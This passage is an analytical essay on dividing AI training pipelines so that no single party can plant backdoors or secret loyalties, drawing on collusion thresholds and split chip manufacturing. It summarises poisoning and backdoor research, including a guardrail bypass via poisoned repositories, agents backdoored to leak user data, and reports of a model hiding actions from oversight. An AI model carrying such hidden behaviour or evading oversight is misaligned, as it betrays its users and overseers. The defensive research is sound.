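# Splitting AI training pipelines so no single party can implant hidden behaviour

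## Hidden behaviour in AI models and the parties who could put it there

An AI training pipeline is the sequence of steps that turns raw data into a finished model, such as the ones behind chatbots and coding assistants. Many organisations usually take part. Some supply data, some rent out computers, some train the model and others test it. Any of them might be dishonest, or employ someone who is, and several could give the model a behaviour that nobody else knows about. One proposed defence is to split the pipeline so that no single party has enough control to plant a hidden behaviour and get it past the others. Chip makers, who often depend on factories they do not fully trust, have tried versions of the same idea.

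### How a model is trained

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. The program converts text into numbers, combines these with the weights through many rounds of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 1.04 trillion weights and uses about 32 billion of them to produce each token.

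The weights start out random. In each training step, the model makes predictions about a batch of text, and the training program measures their error and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The first and largest run of these steps, called pretraining, produces a base model. The *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) that the US developer Anthropic published for its model Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The company drew on public collections of web pages, private third-party datasets, its own web crawler, conversations with consenting users, physical texts and material written by other AI models.

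A base model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further, in a stage called post-training. They train the model on examples of good answers, some written by people and some by other models. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a score, and the training program adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. People often supply the judgements behind the scores. In the system card (a developer's published account of a model and its tests) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes hiring workers through data platforms to choose between answers and to try to make the model misbehave.

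Developers test saved copies of the weights throughout this process, then release the model. Some keep the weights private and sell access over the internet. Others, including Moonshot, publish the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can train the model further.

### Backdoors, triggers, poisoning and secret loyalties

A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a model that appears only under conditions its author chose. For example, a cooking assistant might give sensible recipes but add a spoonful of marmalade whenever the user mentions a lighthouse. The mention of a lighthouse is the trigger, the input or circumstance that switches the backdoor on. A trigger can also be a situation the model infers from context. In *AI Integrity*, a study of how to protect models from tampering, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider a coding model that introduces security flaws only when the surrounding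 files suggest that it is working for the US government.

Poisoning means placing examples in training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. For example, a prankster could post recipes online that always mention lighthouses and marmalade together, which would poison the data if the assistant's developer collected them for training. Poisoning is one way to make a backdoor, though someone with access to the weights has others. Poisoning can also produce effects with no trigger, such as a steady political slant, which testers can find fairly easily because it shows up every time they ask.

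A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to advance a particular person's or group's interests, with or without a trigger. A mild example would be a travel assistant that favours one hotel chain whenever several hotels would suit, and never mentions it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) calls whoever benefits the "principal". *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of that work, sorts these loyalties along two scales. The first is how often the loyalty operates, from only in response to a single password to constantly watching for an opportunity. The second is how much the model works out for itself, from taking one fixed action to choosing whatever would best serve the principal in the situation. The lighthouse recipe is at the low end of both scales.

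A released product has already shown something resembling a secret loyalty. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended, and Kwon and colleagues use it only to illustrate what undisclosed favour towards one person can look like.

The far end of both scales is more speculative. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the awareness and planning to scheme on someone's behalf, though they expected this might change soon. Anthropic has since reported that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat better at hiding its actions from oversight than the company's earlier models. An attacker could also fail to instil a discreet loyalty because, as the essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* points out, training often teaches something other than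 what the trainer intended. For example, researchers who trained models only on insecure computer code got models that endorsed violence and said AIs should enslave humans.

### The parties, in order

**Public web sources.** The first parties in the chain are people who publish web pages or code repositories and have no dealings with the developer. They control only what they publish. They cannot see the developer's filters or find out whether their text passed them, so Banerjee and Aarne describe web poisoning as "spray and pray". It can still work. By their account, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese developer DeepSeek then used to train its R1 model, and users could afterwards get round the model's safety guardrails. Experimenters have planted simple backdoors with as few as 250 documents. The next party receives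 the text in bulk, with a web address and date attached if the collector kept them.

**Data vendors** sell examples for training. Mascarenhas explains in *The One-Year-Old Startup Notching Data Deals For Model Makers* that Scale AI and Surge built a market in material such as professionals' answers to difficult maths and law questions. A vendor can change every example it delivers. It knows what the buyer asked for, but it might not see the rest of the training data or the resulting model. The buyer can read the finished examples but usually has to take the vendor's word for where they came from. Banerjee and Aarne treat poisoning post-training data as mainly an insider's attack, because most of that data is private. A vendor is an insider in this sense even though it is a separate company. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that developers vet post-training data less strictly than text from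 the open web, where developers expect trouble.

No party in the chain has more power than the **base-model maker**. It selects the data, writes the filters and training code, produces the weights, and can see all of these. A company that builds on the model may receive little more than the weights and some documentation. It can run the model, test it and train it further, but it cannot recover a full list of the training documents from the weights, so it relies on the maker's description.

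**The compute provider.** Training runs on thousands of specialised chips, which often belong to someone else. An administrator with enough access to those machines could read or alter the data, code and weights on them. Random changes to the weights are easy to spot because they make the model's errors jump, and developers log those errors throughout training. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about an attacker training a poisoned model elsewhere and substituting it for the real one. A checksum, a short fingerprint computed from a file, exposes a swap of finished weights if the developer recorded the right fingerprint beforehand. During training, the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed fingerprint to compare them with. The provider's own machines also produce the saved weights and logs that the developer gets back.

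The **fine-tuner** takes an existing model and trains it further. It can see and change any of the weights, and it sees its own training data, but often not the data used to train the base model. The weights it passes on mix its own work with the base-model maker's, so if someone later finds a backdoor, the weights alone may not show which of the two put it there.

**The evaluator.** An evaluator tests or inspects the model without changing it, but could leave a problem out of its report. What it can see depends on the developer. Some evaluators can only type questions and read answers, others get the weights, and some get no access. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had, for the first time, no part in testing an Anthropic model before release. The evaluator gives the next party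 findings about the copy it was given, which may not be the copy that the developer releases.

**The integrator**, the last party, assembles everyone's contributions and releases the model. It chooses which saved copy to ship and writes the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. Banerjee and Aarne note that these instructions could contain a trigger. The integrator also adds filters to detect misuse. These are often models too, and someone could poison their training pipelines. The integrator may see everything, or little if its suppliers keep their work secret. Users mostly have no way to check the product they receive.

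### How companies divide the work in practice

One company can fill several of these roles. Anthropic makes its own base models, does the post-training, runs most of the tests in-house and releases the finished models. Outsiders still have smaller roles as sellers of private datasets (whom Anthropic does not name in its training summary), crowd workers and external testers.

The work of building the coding model Composer 2 was more divided. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes the roles of three companies. Moonshot supplied the base model, Kimi K2.5. Cursor, which sells AI tools for programmers, chose it after internal tests of its coding ability and how efficiently it would run. Cursor then trained it further, first on a large body of code and then with reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. Fireworks AI ran the copies of the model that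 attempted those tasks. After every training step, Cursor uploaded the changes in the weights to shared storage, and Fireworks' machines in the US and Europe downloaded them.

Fireworks therefore held each successive version of the model and generated the attempts from which the next version learned. Cursor controlled the training steps and the simulated coding environments. It also did its own testing, on a benchmark drawn from its engineers' real work, where Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. Three companies shared the work, but Cursor was the fine-tuner, evaluator and integrator. The arrangement was not meant as a defence against backdoors. Companies divide work this way because it is cheaper and faster, and they can recombine it for similar reasons. In August 2026 Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company, which would give Cursor access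 to SpaceX's chips. The purchase put a fine-tuner and a large supplier of computing power under the same owner.

### Why reading the weights does not reveal a backdoor

A programmer who wants ordinary software to misbehave for one customer has to write that into the source code, perhaps as one line that checks the customer's name and another that does the damage. A reviewer who reads the code can find those lines, but might overlook them.

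A model has no such lines. The same program can run an honest model and a backdoored one, with the only difference being in the weights. Someone who opens the file sees a trillion unlabelled numbers like 0.0132 and −0.0071. Each number affects many unrelated behaviours, and the rule about lighthouses may consist of tiny changes to a great many of them. Comparing the weights with an earlier, trusted copy does not settle whether the model has a backdoor, because honest training changes the weights too.

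Testing a model can also miss hidden behaviour, because a tester who never uses the trigger never sees the behaviour. Kwon and colleagues cite an experiment by Lamerton and Roger, who trained narrow secret loyalties into small open models. Auditors who had a realistic degree of access and could only question the models failed to tell them from normal ones. Asking the models directly about their loyalties never revealed them, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind of loyalty to look for.

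Researchers with access to a model's weights can learn more by running the model than by reading the weights. They can record the intermediate numbers and look for patterns that accompany suspicious behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne think such methods can often catch backdoors that questioning the model misses, but they warn that thorough inspection of a very large model is expensive and that an attacker can design a backdoor to evade known methods. Loyalties pose an extra problem because any capable model contains a lot of information about major governments and companies. Kwon and colleagues concede that a loyalty to one of them may be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge about it.

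### Who would want to

Banerjee and Aarne name four kinds of attacker. They consider states the most likely, since states have the money, the skill and a record of sabotaging foreign technology, although exposure would carry diplomatic costs. Insiders come next, including senior executives, who can often override the controls that apply to everyone else. The third kind is a misaligned AI system, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend. Such a system might tamper with the training of its successor, though Banerjee and Aarne doubted that current models could do so. Terrorist groups, the fourth kind, might well try, but would probably be limited to crude poisoning of public data. Ordinary criminals are left out because ransomware and theft pay better. These are judgements, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" in its own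 models as low.

The four parties can also work together, and a state that recruits an employee already combines two of them. But an attacker needs only one party as long as a single base-model maker or fine-tuner can plant a backdoor that nobody can detect and pass the model on. Can training be divided so that no single dishonest party can do this?

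## When dividing the work forces an attacker to find a partner

Dividing the work stops a lone attacker only if every attack requires something that a second party controls. The relevant measure is the collusion threshold, the smallest number of parties who can together implant a backdoor that passes every check. If one data vendor can do it alone, the threshold is one, even if twenty other companies take part. If the threshold is two or more, a dishonest party has to find a partner, who might refuse or report the approach.

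The threshold is determined by the attack that needs the fewest parties. A developer could make it very hard for the fine-tuner to implant hidden behaviour alone, but the threshold would stay at one if the compute provider could still do so.

### Why working in sequence does not help

In most pipelines, each party finishes its part and hands the result to the next. Suppose that, for the cooking assistant with the marmalade backdoor, one company sells the recipes, another trains the base model and a third fine-tunes it. Each could implant the backdoor without help from the others. The recipe seller could slip in examples with marmalade, the base-model maker could train the behaviour in directly, and the fine-tuner could add it at the end. Users would then have to worry about three companies instead of the one that could have done all three jobs.

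Honest training at a later stage often leaves backdoors in place, so it is not a reliable defence. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools), cites research in which backdoors in base models remained after later adaptation.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested three places where an attacker could enter the same pipeline. They trained small open models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, to browse websites and handle customer service. In some experiments, the attacker supplied training data. In others, the attacker supplied the base model, which an honest developer then fine-tuned on clean data. In the rest, the attacker had no dealings with the developer and controlled only some of the web pages or tools that a stronger model used while generating training examples.

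All three attacks worked. A small number of poisoned examples was enough to make an agent leak confidential user information more than 80% of the time when the trigger appeared. Four models designed to screen for harmful activity and a method that examines the weights all failed to prevent this. Further reinforcement learning improved the agent's performance on ordinary tasks but did not remove the backdoor. Large developers train much bigger models and may check them more carefully, so these success rates might not apply to them. But if even one of these attacks succeeds, the threshold falls to one party.

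People who guard nuclear sites have a similar problem. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could backfire, partly because any new guard might be working with the attackers. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), Bunn agreed and added that sites hiring in a hurry tend to do weaker background checks. But he also pointed out that a larger force has enough people for a two-person rule wherever one insider could cause a catastrophe. Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule. Any added guard might still be working with the attackers, but under such a rule that guard can't act alone.

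### Three ways to raise the threshold

A developer can hide information that an attacker would need, require several parties' work to agree, or have an independent party check the result.

In cryptography, *split knowledge* means that separate people or teams each hold part of some data so that none of them knows the whole, according to the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency. The glossary's entry for *key share* describes a stronger version, in which a set number of shares can rebuild a secret key but one fewer gives no information about it. For example, if any three of five shares can rebuild the key, two thieves with one share each learn nothing about it.

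Training has no such guarantee, because a party can often do harm with only its own part. The attackers in Boisvert and colleagues' experiments needed to know what the agent's inputs looked like and which actions it could take, and developers often publish both. They did not need the weights, the other training data or the details of the training run, so hiding the weights from a dishonest data vendor would not have stopped the attack.

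To require agreement, the integrator has several parties do the same job separately and accepts a result only if enough of them produce it. Three teams could each train a cooking assistant on different recipes. If only one assistant suggests marmalade, the other two outvote it, so a dishonest team needs a second team to install the same behaviour with the same trigger. A single traitor can also do less damage in a larger group. Bunn observes that one traitor among five guards facing three attackers is serious trouble, but one among twenty should make little difference. However, the developer pays for the same job several times, and the vote is worthless if all the teams started from the same backdoored base model.

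An independent checker might test the finished model or confirm that another party did the work it promised, but it does not contribute to the model itself. An attacker has to recruit the checker or get past it. If a backdoor can get past an honest checker, the attacker still needs no partner, although the check may catch many other attacks. A check also doesn't protect against parties who can change the model afterwards.

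Hiring more checkers may help less than expected if each leaves the hard work to the others. Sagan modelled this for guards by assuming that each recruit cut everybody's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, which made a force of six useless. Bunn showed that the result depends heavily on the formula. If each recruit instead multiplied everybody's effectiveness by 0.85, a larger force did far better and never became useless. He knew of no public data showing which formula was closer to the truth.

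### Two keys and four signatures

The idea dates back to at least 1975, when the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed "separation of privilege" among their principles for protecting information in computers. They argued that a lock needing two keys is safer than a lock needing one, because different people or organisations can hold the keys. No single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to open it. They credited the observation to fellow computer scientist Roger Needham, and gave the examples of bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people both give the correct command.

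In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson brought a related rule, called separation of duty, into computer security from accounting. When a company buys something, different employees authorise the order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorise the payment. If one employee did all four jobs, he could pay an invented supplier for goods that never existed. With four employees, the records of a fake purchase will not match unless some of them conspire. Clark and Wilson acknowledged that collusion defeats the rule, but said the rule had worked well against fraud in practice. They also suggested choosing the employees at random for each transaction, so that conspirators could not count on working together.

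US government security guidance still includes the rule. The text reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* says separating duties helps reduce "the risk of malevolent activity without collusion". For example, staff who control access to a system should not also run its audits.

Separating duties works in accounting partly because it produces records that can be compared. An order, a delivery note and an invoice all describe the same goods, so a clerk can check them against each other. Splitting AI training between companies doesn't produce matching records like these. A fine-tuner's weights are supposed to differ from the base model's, so a difference between the two files isn't evidence of tampering.

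### Who would have to conspire in an eight-party pipeline

A pipeline might have three data vendors, a base-model maker, a compute provider, a fine-tuner, an integrator and an evaluator. Everyone except the evaluator can change the model, either directly or through its training data, so there are seven possible attackers. The evaluator can help an attacker only by not reporting what it finds.

The table gives the smallest groups that could succeed under different arrangements. It covers the worst case, in which each of the seven contributors has the skill to plant a backdoor that the others will not notice.

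| Arrangement | Smallest groups that succeed | Collusion threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No evaluation, or an evaluator that the backdoor can get past | Any one of the seven | 1 |
| Three models vote, each trained on one vendor's data, with the other parties shared and no evaluation | Any two vendors; or the base-model maker, compute provider, fine-tuner or integrator alone | 1 |
| The evaluator catches every backdoor, but nobody confirms that the released model is the tested one | The integrator alone; or the evaluator with any one of the other six | 1 |
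| The evaluator catches every backdoor, and users can confirm that they have the tested model | The evaluator with any one of the seven | 2 |

Voting guards against a lone vendor, but four other parties can still act alone. Even a perfect evaluator does not increase the number of parties an attack requires if the integrator can submit one model for testing and ship another. To prevent that, the evaluator could publish a checksum of the weights it tested, though users can check the shipped model against it only if they have that model's weights. The evaluator would also have to test the standing instructions and filters that go with the model.

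Each party in the table is a separate organisation. In the pipeline behind Composer 2, Cursor filled three of these roles, so an attack that combined those roles would have needed only one company. Similarly, if one engineer at a company can replace the weights without a colleague's approval, an outside attacker needs to recruit only that engineer.

### What a second conspirator is worth

To see how much difference the threshold can make, suppose each of the seven parties who can change the model has a 1% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. The 1% figure is invented, since nobody knows the real chances, which would vary a great deal between parties.

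If any one corrupt party is enough, the chance of a backdoor is the chance that at least one of the seven is corrupt:

1 − 0.99⁷ ≈ 6.8%

If an attack needs any two of them, subtract the chance that exactly one is corrupt:

1 − 0.99⁷ − (7 × 0.01 × 0.99⁶) ≈ 0.2%

A backdoor is about 33 times less likely if the attacker needs a partner. Adding parties still increases the risk, because it creates more possible pairs. Going from seven parties to fourteen roughly doubles the chance that at least one is corrupt, to 13%, and roughly quadruples the chance that at least two are corrupt, to 0.8%.

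Now suppose that one corrupt party is enough to plant a backdoor, but an evaluator inspects the model. The evaluator also has a 1% chance of being corrupt, in which case it reports nothing. When honest, it catches 80% of backdoors. The chance that one gets through is:

6.8% × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 1.4%

A 1.4% risk is much better than 6.8%, but about seven times worse than the 0.2% risk when an attack needs two conspirators. Almost all of the 1.4% comes from honest evaluators missing backdoors, and only 0.07 percentage points come from a corrupt evaluator. To match the 0.2% figure, an honest evaluator would have to catch about 98% of backdoors. This calculation does not show whether real evaluators come close to that rate.

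These calculations assume that the parties are independent. Suppose there is also a 0.5% chance that one actor, such as a government, secretly controls all of them. This would raise the total risk from the 0.2% posed by two separately corrupt parties to about 0.7%. Requiring two conspirators would still be worthwhile, because the total would be about 7.3% if one were enough. But requiring three or four would barely help, because an actor who controls every party can meet any threshold. Parties can also fail together for more ordinary reasons, such as relying on the same software.

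The 0.2% estimate could also be too high, because it includes every case with two corrupt parties, and some pairs might not work together. Spies for rival governments, for example, might prefer to sabotage each other. But a corrupt party with no partner can try to recruit an honest party. If it had a one-in-ten chance of succeeding, the risk would rise from 0.2% to about 0.9%.

### Why a partner might not share the attacker's aims

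A partner does not have to want a backdoor. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a survey of collusion in machine learning, gives the example of two people attacking the same model for different reasons. One wants to find an input that fools it and sends many queries before one works. The other wants to copy the model and could use the failed attempts as training data. The two could split the cost of the queries, or one could sell the results to the other. Criminals already trade this way, for example when one gang steals personal data and another buys it for identity theft.

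The same could happen in a training pipeline. A fine-tuner short of money might sell a data vendor the details of its filters without asking why the vendor wanted them. A developer therefore cannot assume that a threshold of two is safe just because its suppliers have nothing in common.

Duddu and colleagues divide collusion into two types. In "train-test" collusion, one attacker poisons the training data so that another's attack on the finished model works better. In "test-time" collusion, both attackers target the finished model, and one uses what the other has learned. The survey covers 28 papers on the first type and 12 on the second. From these papers, they derived the rule of thumb that collusion is promising when one attack produces something that makes the other easier. They tried this rule on five pairs of attacks that nobody had tested before, using image classifiers.

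| What one attacker did | What the other was trying to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned the training data | Copy the model by querying it | Usually worse. On images in 100 categories, the copy's accuracy fell from 56% to 35% at the lowest level of poisoning, with the most queries |
| Copied the model | Work out the make-up of its training data | Better. Accuracy at telling a 45% share of one sex from a 55% share rose from 70% to 99% on celebrity photos |
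| Reconstructed training images | Tell whether a given image was in the training data | Slightly better. At a fixed rate of false alarms, detection rose from 1.5% to at most 3.5% on one dataset, and from 2.5% to 2.8% on another |
| Reconstructed training images | Infer a private attribute of a person, such as sex | Better. A score on which guessing gets 50% rose from 69% to 74% on celebrity photos |
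| Reconstructed training images | Work out the make-up of the training data | Better. The largest gain was from 63% to 88% |

The rule of thumb predicted all five results, including the failure. But the poisoning in that case also cut the original model's accuracy from 62% to 34%, which a developer would notice immediately, so the result is weak evidence about a poisoner who leaves ordinary performance intact. Duddu and colleagues also caution that their rule rests on correlations and that five cases cannot show how generally it holds.

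Duddu and colleagues mostly study attackers who make each other more effective, rather than attackers who need a partner to attack at all. They list data providers, model providers and model trainers as parties who can each poison or backdoor a model. They also list suppliers of training code, who are missing from the eight-party example and would add another possible lone attacker. None of their five experiments involves a pipeline in which planting a backdoor takes two people.

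An attacker who already has a model's weights does not need an accomplice to copy the model, and one who has all the training data does not need an accomplice to reconstruct it. Partial access reduces this need but does not remove it. A developer who hides information to force attackers to work together therefore has to keep it hidden, because a single leak could let one of them work alone.

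## Split manufacturing: hiding part of a chip from the factory that makes it

Chip designers have tried to hide information from attackers so that an attack requires a partner. In split manufacturing, one factory makes the lower layers of a chip and another makes the upper layers, so the first factory never sees the complete design. The main worry is a hardware trojan, a malicious change to a chip's circuit that is the counterpart of a backdoor in a model. Most chip companies own no factory and send their designs to contract manufacturers. A manufacturer with the complete design could add a trojan, copy the design, or make and sell extra chips without permission.

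### How two factories make one chip

The bottom layer of a chip contains transistors, tiny switches that form gates. Each gate does a simple logical operation, such as outputting a 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. Layers of metal wiring above the transistors connect the gates, and engineers number these layers upwards from M1. Only a few factories can make the transistors and the lowest wires, which are the finest parts. The upper wires are thicker, so an older factory can make them.

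The work then goes as follows:

1. A trusted design team lays out the whole chip and chooses a wiring layer at which to split it.
2. The team sends the advanced, untrusted factory the plans for the transistors and for the wiring up to that layer.
3. The untrusted factory makes these parts on silicon wafers and ships the unfinished wafers.
4. A trusted factory adds the remaining wiring, using plans that the untrusted factory has never seen.
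5. The design team, or someone else it trusts, tests the finished chips.

The two factories' work has to fit together. The trusted factory connects its wiring to the layer below through vertical metal plugs, called vias, and each via has to land on a wire with some margin on both sides. Perez and Pagliarini (2020), in *A Survey on Split Manufacturing*, give the basic rule:

width of the lower wire ≥ width of the via + 2 × margin

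For example, a via 100 nanometres wide with a 20-nanometre margin on each side needs a wire at least 140 nanometres wide. Older trusted factories tend to make wider vias, so the design team has to leave more space for them.

Suppose an employee of the untrusted factory wants the chip to leak a secret encryption key. With the complete layout, the employee could trace the wires to the gates that handle the key and attach a trojan there. In a split chip, many of those wires stop at the top of the unfinished wafer. The employee can see each gate's type but may not be able to tell which gates handle the key. A trojan in the wrong place might do nothing useful, or might break the chip so obviously that testers notice.

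Splitting the chip at a lower layer hides more wires. In one design of 847,000 gates, a split at the eighth metal layer (M8) would leave 1.2% as many loose wire ends as a split at the second (M2). But the lowest wires are nearly as fine as the transistors. Polla (2011), in *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)*, a presentation to prospective government contractors, pointed out that making the first layers of wiring requires as advanced a factory as making the transistors. A company with a trusted factory that advanced would have little reason to use an untrusted one.

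### From a white paper to working chips

Perez and Pagliarini trace the idea to a white paper that Carnegie Mellon and Stanford universities sent to DARPA, the US military's research agency, around 2006. IARPA, the equivalent agency for US intelligence, later funded much of the research through its Trusted Integrated Chips programme. IARPA says the programme was meant to give US researchers and companies access to the best commercial factories while protecting designs and making sure that the factories built the chips as designed.

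Polla, presenting the programme for IARPA in July 2011, said US policy was not keeping up with the dominance of the big commercial factories. The programme would start with 130-nanometre technology, which was already old, and move towards 22 nanometres over four years. One aim was "near 100% assurance" that chips contained no malicious circuitry.

Researchers have made working chips this way. Perez and Pagliarini cite three demonstrations, including *Building trusted ICs using split fabrication* (Vaidyanathan, Das and colleagues, 2014), and report almost no manufacturing faults and a performance overhead of about 5%. The same Carnegie Mellon group also made small memory circuits at 130 nanometres, using a GlobalFoundries factory in Singapore as the untrusted factory and an IBM factory in Burlington as the trusted one. Compared with conventional circuits made entirely in Singapore, the split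 versions ran at the same speed, took up 75% of the area and used 88% of the power. However, the savings came from a new way of designing the memory, which the group used only in the split versions.

Other researchers made a split chip at 65 nanometres, and *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* (2022), a paper on strengthening the method, mentions successful demonstrations at 28 nanometres. All this is good evidence that two factories can build one chip, but little evidence on whether the untrusted factory could work out the missing wiring.

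Commercial adoption has been harder. Perez and Pagliarini found that competing factories rarely cooperate, and an alliance between IBM, Samsung and GlobalFoundries that might have helped no longer exists. Chip companies also buy ready-made blocks, such as memories, from other firms. These blocks often use four or five layers of wiring, and their makers don't offer versions that a customer can split.

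### Counting the gates that look the same

In 2013 Imeson and colleagues proposed a way to measure how much a split chip hides. They assumed an attacker who works at the untrusted factory and has also stolen the netlist, a complete list of the chip's gates and the connections between them. Perez and Pagliarini argue that split manufacturing makes little sense against such an attacker, since someone with the netlist already has the design. This is true if the attacker wants to steal the design, but a saboteur also needs to know where each gate is on the silicon, which the netlist doesn't show. The saboteur has to match the gates on the list to the gates on the wafer, using the visible wires. If the designer hides the right wires, several gates on the wafer will match the same gate on the list equally well.

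A gate is *k-secure* if this attacker cannot tell it apart from at least k − 1 other gates. A chip's k is the k of its least protected gate. If some gates have two look-alikes and the rest have four, the chip's k is 3.

Suppose a chip has k = 8 and the gate a saboteur needs to alter has exactly seven look-alikes. A saboteur who picks one of the eight at random has a 12.5% chance of altering the right gate. Altering all eight guarantees hitting it, but gives inspectors eight changes to find instead of one. The protection therefore depends on how often inspectors notice a change. The table shows the saboteur's chance of altering the right gate undetected, for three invented detection rates. These chances hold if inspectors notice or miss each change independently and altering the other seven gates does not spoil the attack.

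| Chance of noticing one altered gate | No hiding | Alter one of eight | Alter all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 12% | 66% |
| 20% | 80% | 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 0.4% |

If inspectors notice only 5% of changes, the saboteur's best option is to alter all eight gates, which succeeds 66% of the time, compared with 95% without the hiding. If they notice 20%, the best option is to alter four gates, which succeeds about 20% of the time. If they notice half, the saboteur can succeed at most about 6% of the time. So k-security works much better when combined with decent inspection than when used in place of it.

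### The encryption chip and the price of a higher k

Imeson and colleagues' main example was a circuit of about 35,000 gates for DES, an old encryption standard. They considered a trojan that would reveal the secret key and reported k = 256 for the gate it had to alter. An attacker could try a small trojan with a 1-in-256 chance of success, or use one of 1,280 gates that would be certain to succeed but would need the chip to encrypt about 255 times as many messages.

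In *On the Limitations of Obfuscating Redundant Circuits in Frustrating Hardware Trojan Implantation*, Weidler, Gerdes and Chantem simulated a smaller trojan, with only 256 gates, that interfered with all 256 candidates at once. It recovered the key 75% of the time and needed only two messages. DES repeats the same operation 16 times, so interfering with the wrong repetition can still reveal something about the key. On AES, the standard that replaced DES, a trojan of 800 gates succeeded 99.9% of the time. The look-alikes protected these circuits poorly because interfering with the wrong ones did the attacker little harm.

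Weidler and colleagues also tried to reproduce the hiding procedure, with code and help from its original authors, but the DES example ran for more than 135 days on one machine without finishing. They therefore assumed that the defence had achieved the best hiding it could.

Raising k adds large overheads even on very small circuits. *A Modern Approach to IP Protection and Trojan Prevention* (Patnaik, Ashraf and colleagues, 2019) reports results for c432, a standard test circuit with fewer than 200 gates. Reaching k = 8 added overheads of 61% in power, 207% in area and 82% in performance. Hiding every wire gave k = 48, with 477% more wiring. A later method by Li and colleagues protects only the most vulnerable gates and adds dummy ones that look like them. On the same circuit, k = 15 required 18% more area and 180% more wiring, and k = 25 required 58% more area and 295% more wiring.

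The choice of gates also limits k. When Patnaik and colleagues built c432 from seven types of gate, three types appeared only five times each, so k could not exceed 5 without dummies. With three types of gate, the limit was 30. They therefore suggest planning for look-alikes when first choosing the gates, instead of hiding wires in a finished design. They report that combining this approach with two stacked chips would give a saboteur a 0.25% chance of placing a targeted trojan correctly in one of their larger test circuits.

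### Who has to be honest

Split manufacturing depends on a trusted party choosing which wires to hide and a trusted factory adding them. It also doesn't protect against dishonest designers. An engineer who can alter the circuit, or a supplier of ready-made blocks, could add a trojan before anyone splits the layout, and both factories would then build it as instructed. Splitting can force a dishonest employee of the untrusted factory to find a partner who knows the hidden wiring, which raises the collusion threshold for that attack to two. But the threshold for the whole chip is still one if a single designer can plant a trojan alone.

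The usual analysis also assumes that the untrusted factory has no finished chip to study. *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* gives two reasons why this might hold. The new chip does not exist yet, and if the factory made an earlier version, the customer may be a government body that would not hand one over. To keep trojans out, the hidden part of the design has to stay secret only until the factory has made its last wafer, because anyone there who learned the entire design later could not change chips that had already left. Preventing copying requires secrecy for much longer.

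### How attackers guess the missing wires

Even without a finished chip, an attacker can learn a lot from the lower layers. Design software puts connected gates close together because shorter wires make a chip faster and save power. In 2013 Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri used this in what they called a proximity attack. For each loose end, their program ruled out partners that would create an impossible circuit, then connected the loose end to the nearest remaining partner. On circuits of up to about 3,500 gates, it recovered 96% of the missing connections on average.

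That attack relied partly on the circuit being divided into separate blocks, but modern designers often don't divide circuits this way. Wang and colleagues developed a *network-flow attack* for circuits without such blocks. It matches all the loose ends together, looking for the most plausible overall set of connections. Besides distance, it uses the direction each wire was heading when it stopped, how much each gate can drive and how quickly signals have to arrive. On a circuit of about 3,500 gates, it recovered 93% of connections, compared with 42% for the original method. On one of about 94,000 gates, it recovered 17%, compared with less than 1%.

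A *SAT attack* is named after satisfiability, the problem of finding values that make a set of logical statements true. The attacker treats the missing wiring as a large set of switches in unknown positions and compares the resulting circuit with a real, working chip. Each comparison rules out some positions, until the only ones left produce a circuit that gives the same output as the chip for every input. The wiring of this circuit may still differ from the original.

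The table gives the results that Perez and Pagliarini collected, along with what each attacker had besides the lower layers.

| Attack | Size of circuit | Best result | What else the attacker had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity (2013) | Up to 3,513 gates | 96% of connections, on average | Nothing |
| Network-flow (2018) | 94,249 gates | 17% of connections | Nothing |
| Proximity, using gate positions and wire routes (2016) | 847,000 gates | 5.5% of connections | The full netlist |
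| Machine learning (2018) | 847,000 gates | 2.6% of connections | Complete layouts to learn from |
| SAT (2019) | Up to about 190,000 gates | A logically equivalent circuit every time | A working chip |

Larger circuits seem harder to reconstruct. The network-flow results are the best evidence, because the same researchers ran the same attack on both small and large circuits. Comparisons between other rows are less reliable, since the researchers split their circuits at different layers and gave their attackers different information. Perez and Pagliarini complain that the field has no agreed set of test circuits, and that the most popular small ones were made to test chips for faults and contain no encryption.

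The low figures for the largest circuit also understate what the attackers learned. One version of the 2016 attack put the correct partner on a shortlist 82% of the time, although it chose the right one less than 1% of the time. An attacker with another clue might be able to narrow those lists.

The SAT result raises more concern about access to finished chips than about splitting itself. If a factory can buy the finished chip, hiding the upper wires may not protect the design for long. But SAT attacks can also fail to finish in the time allowed. When Patnaik and colleagues tried one on their own stacked chips, with some of the connections left for it to solve, it took 8 to 16 hours on small circuits and had not finished the larger ones after 72 hours.

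### Making the wires harder to guess

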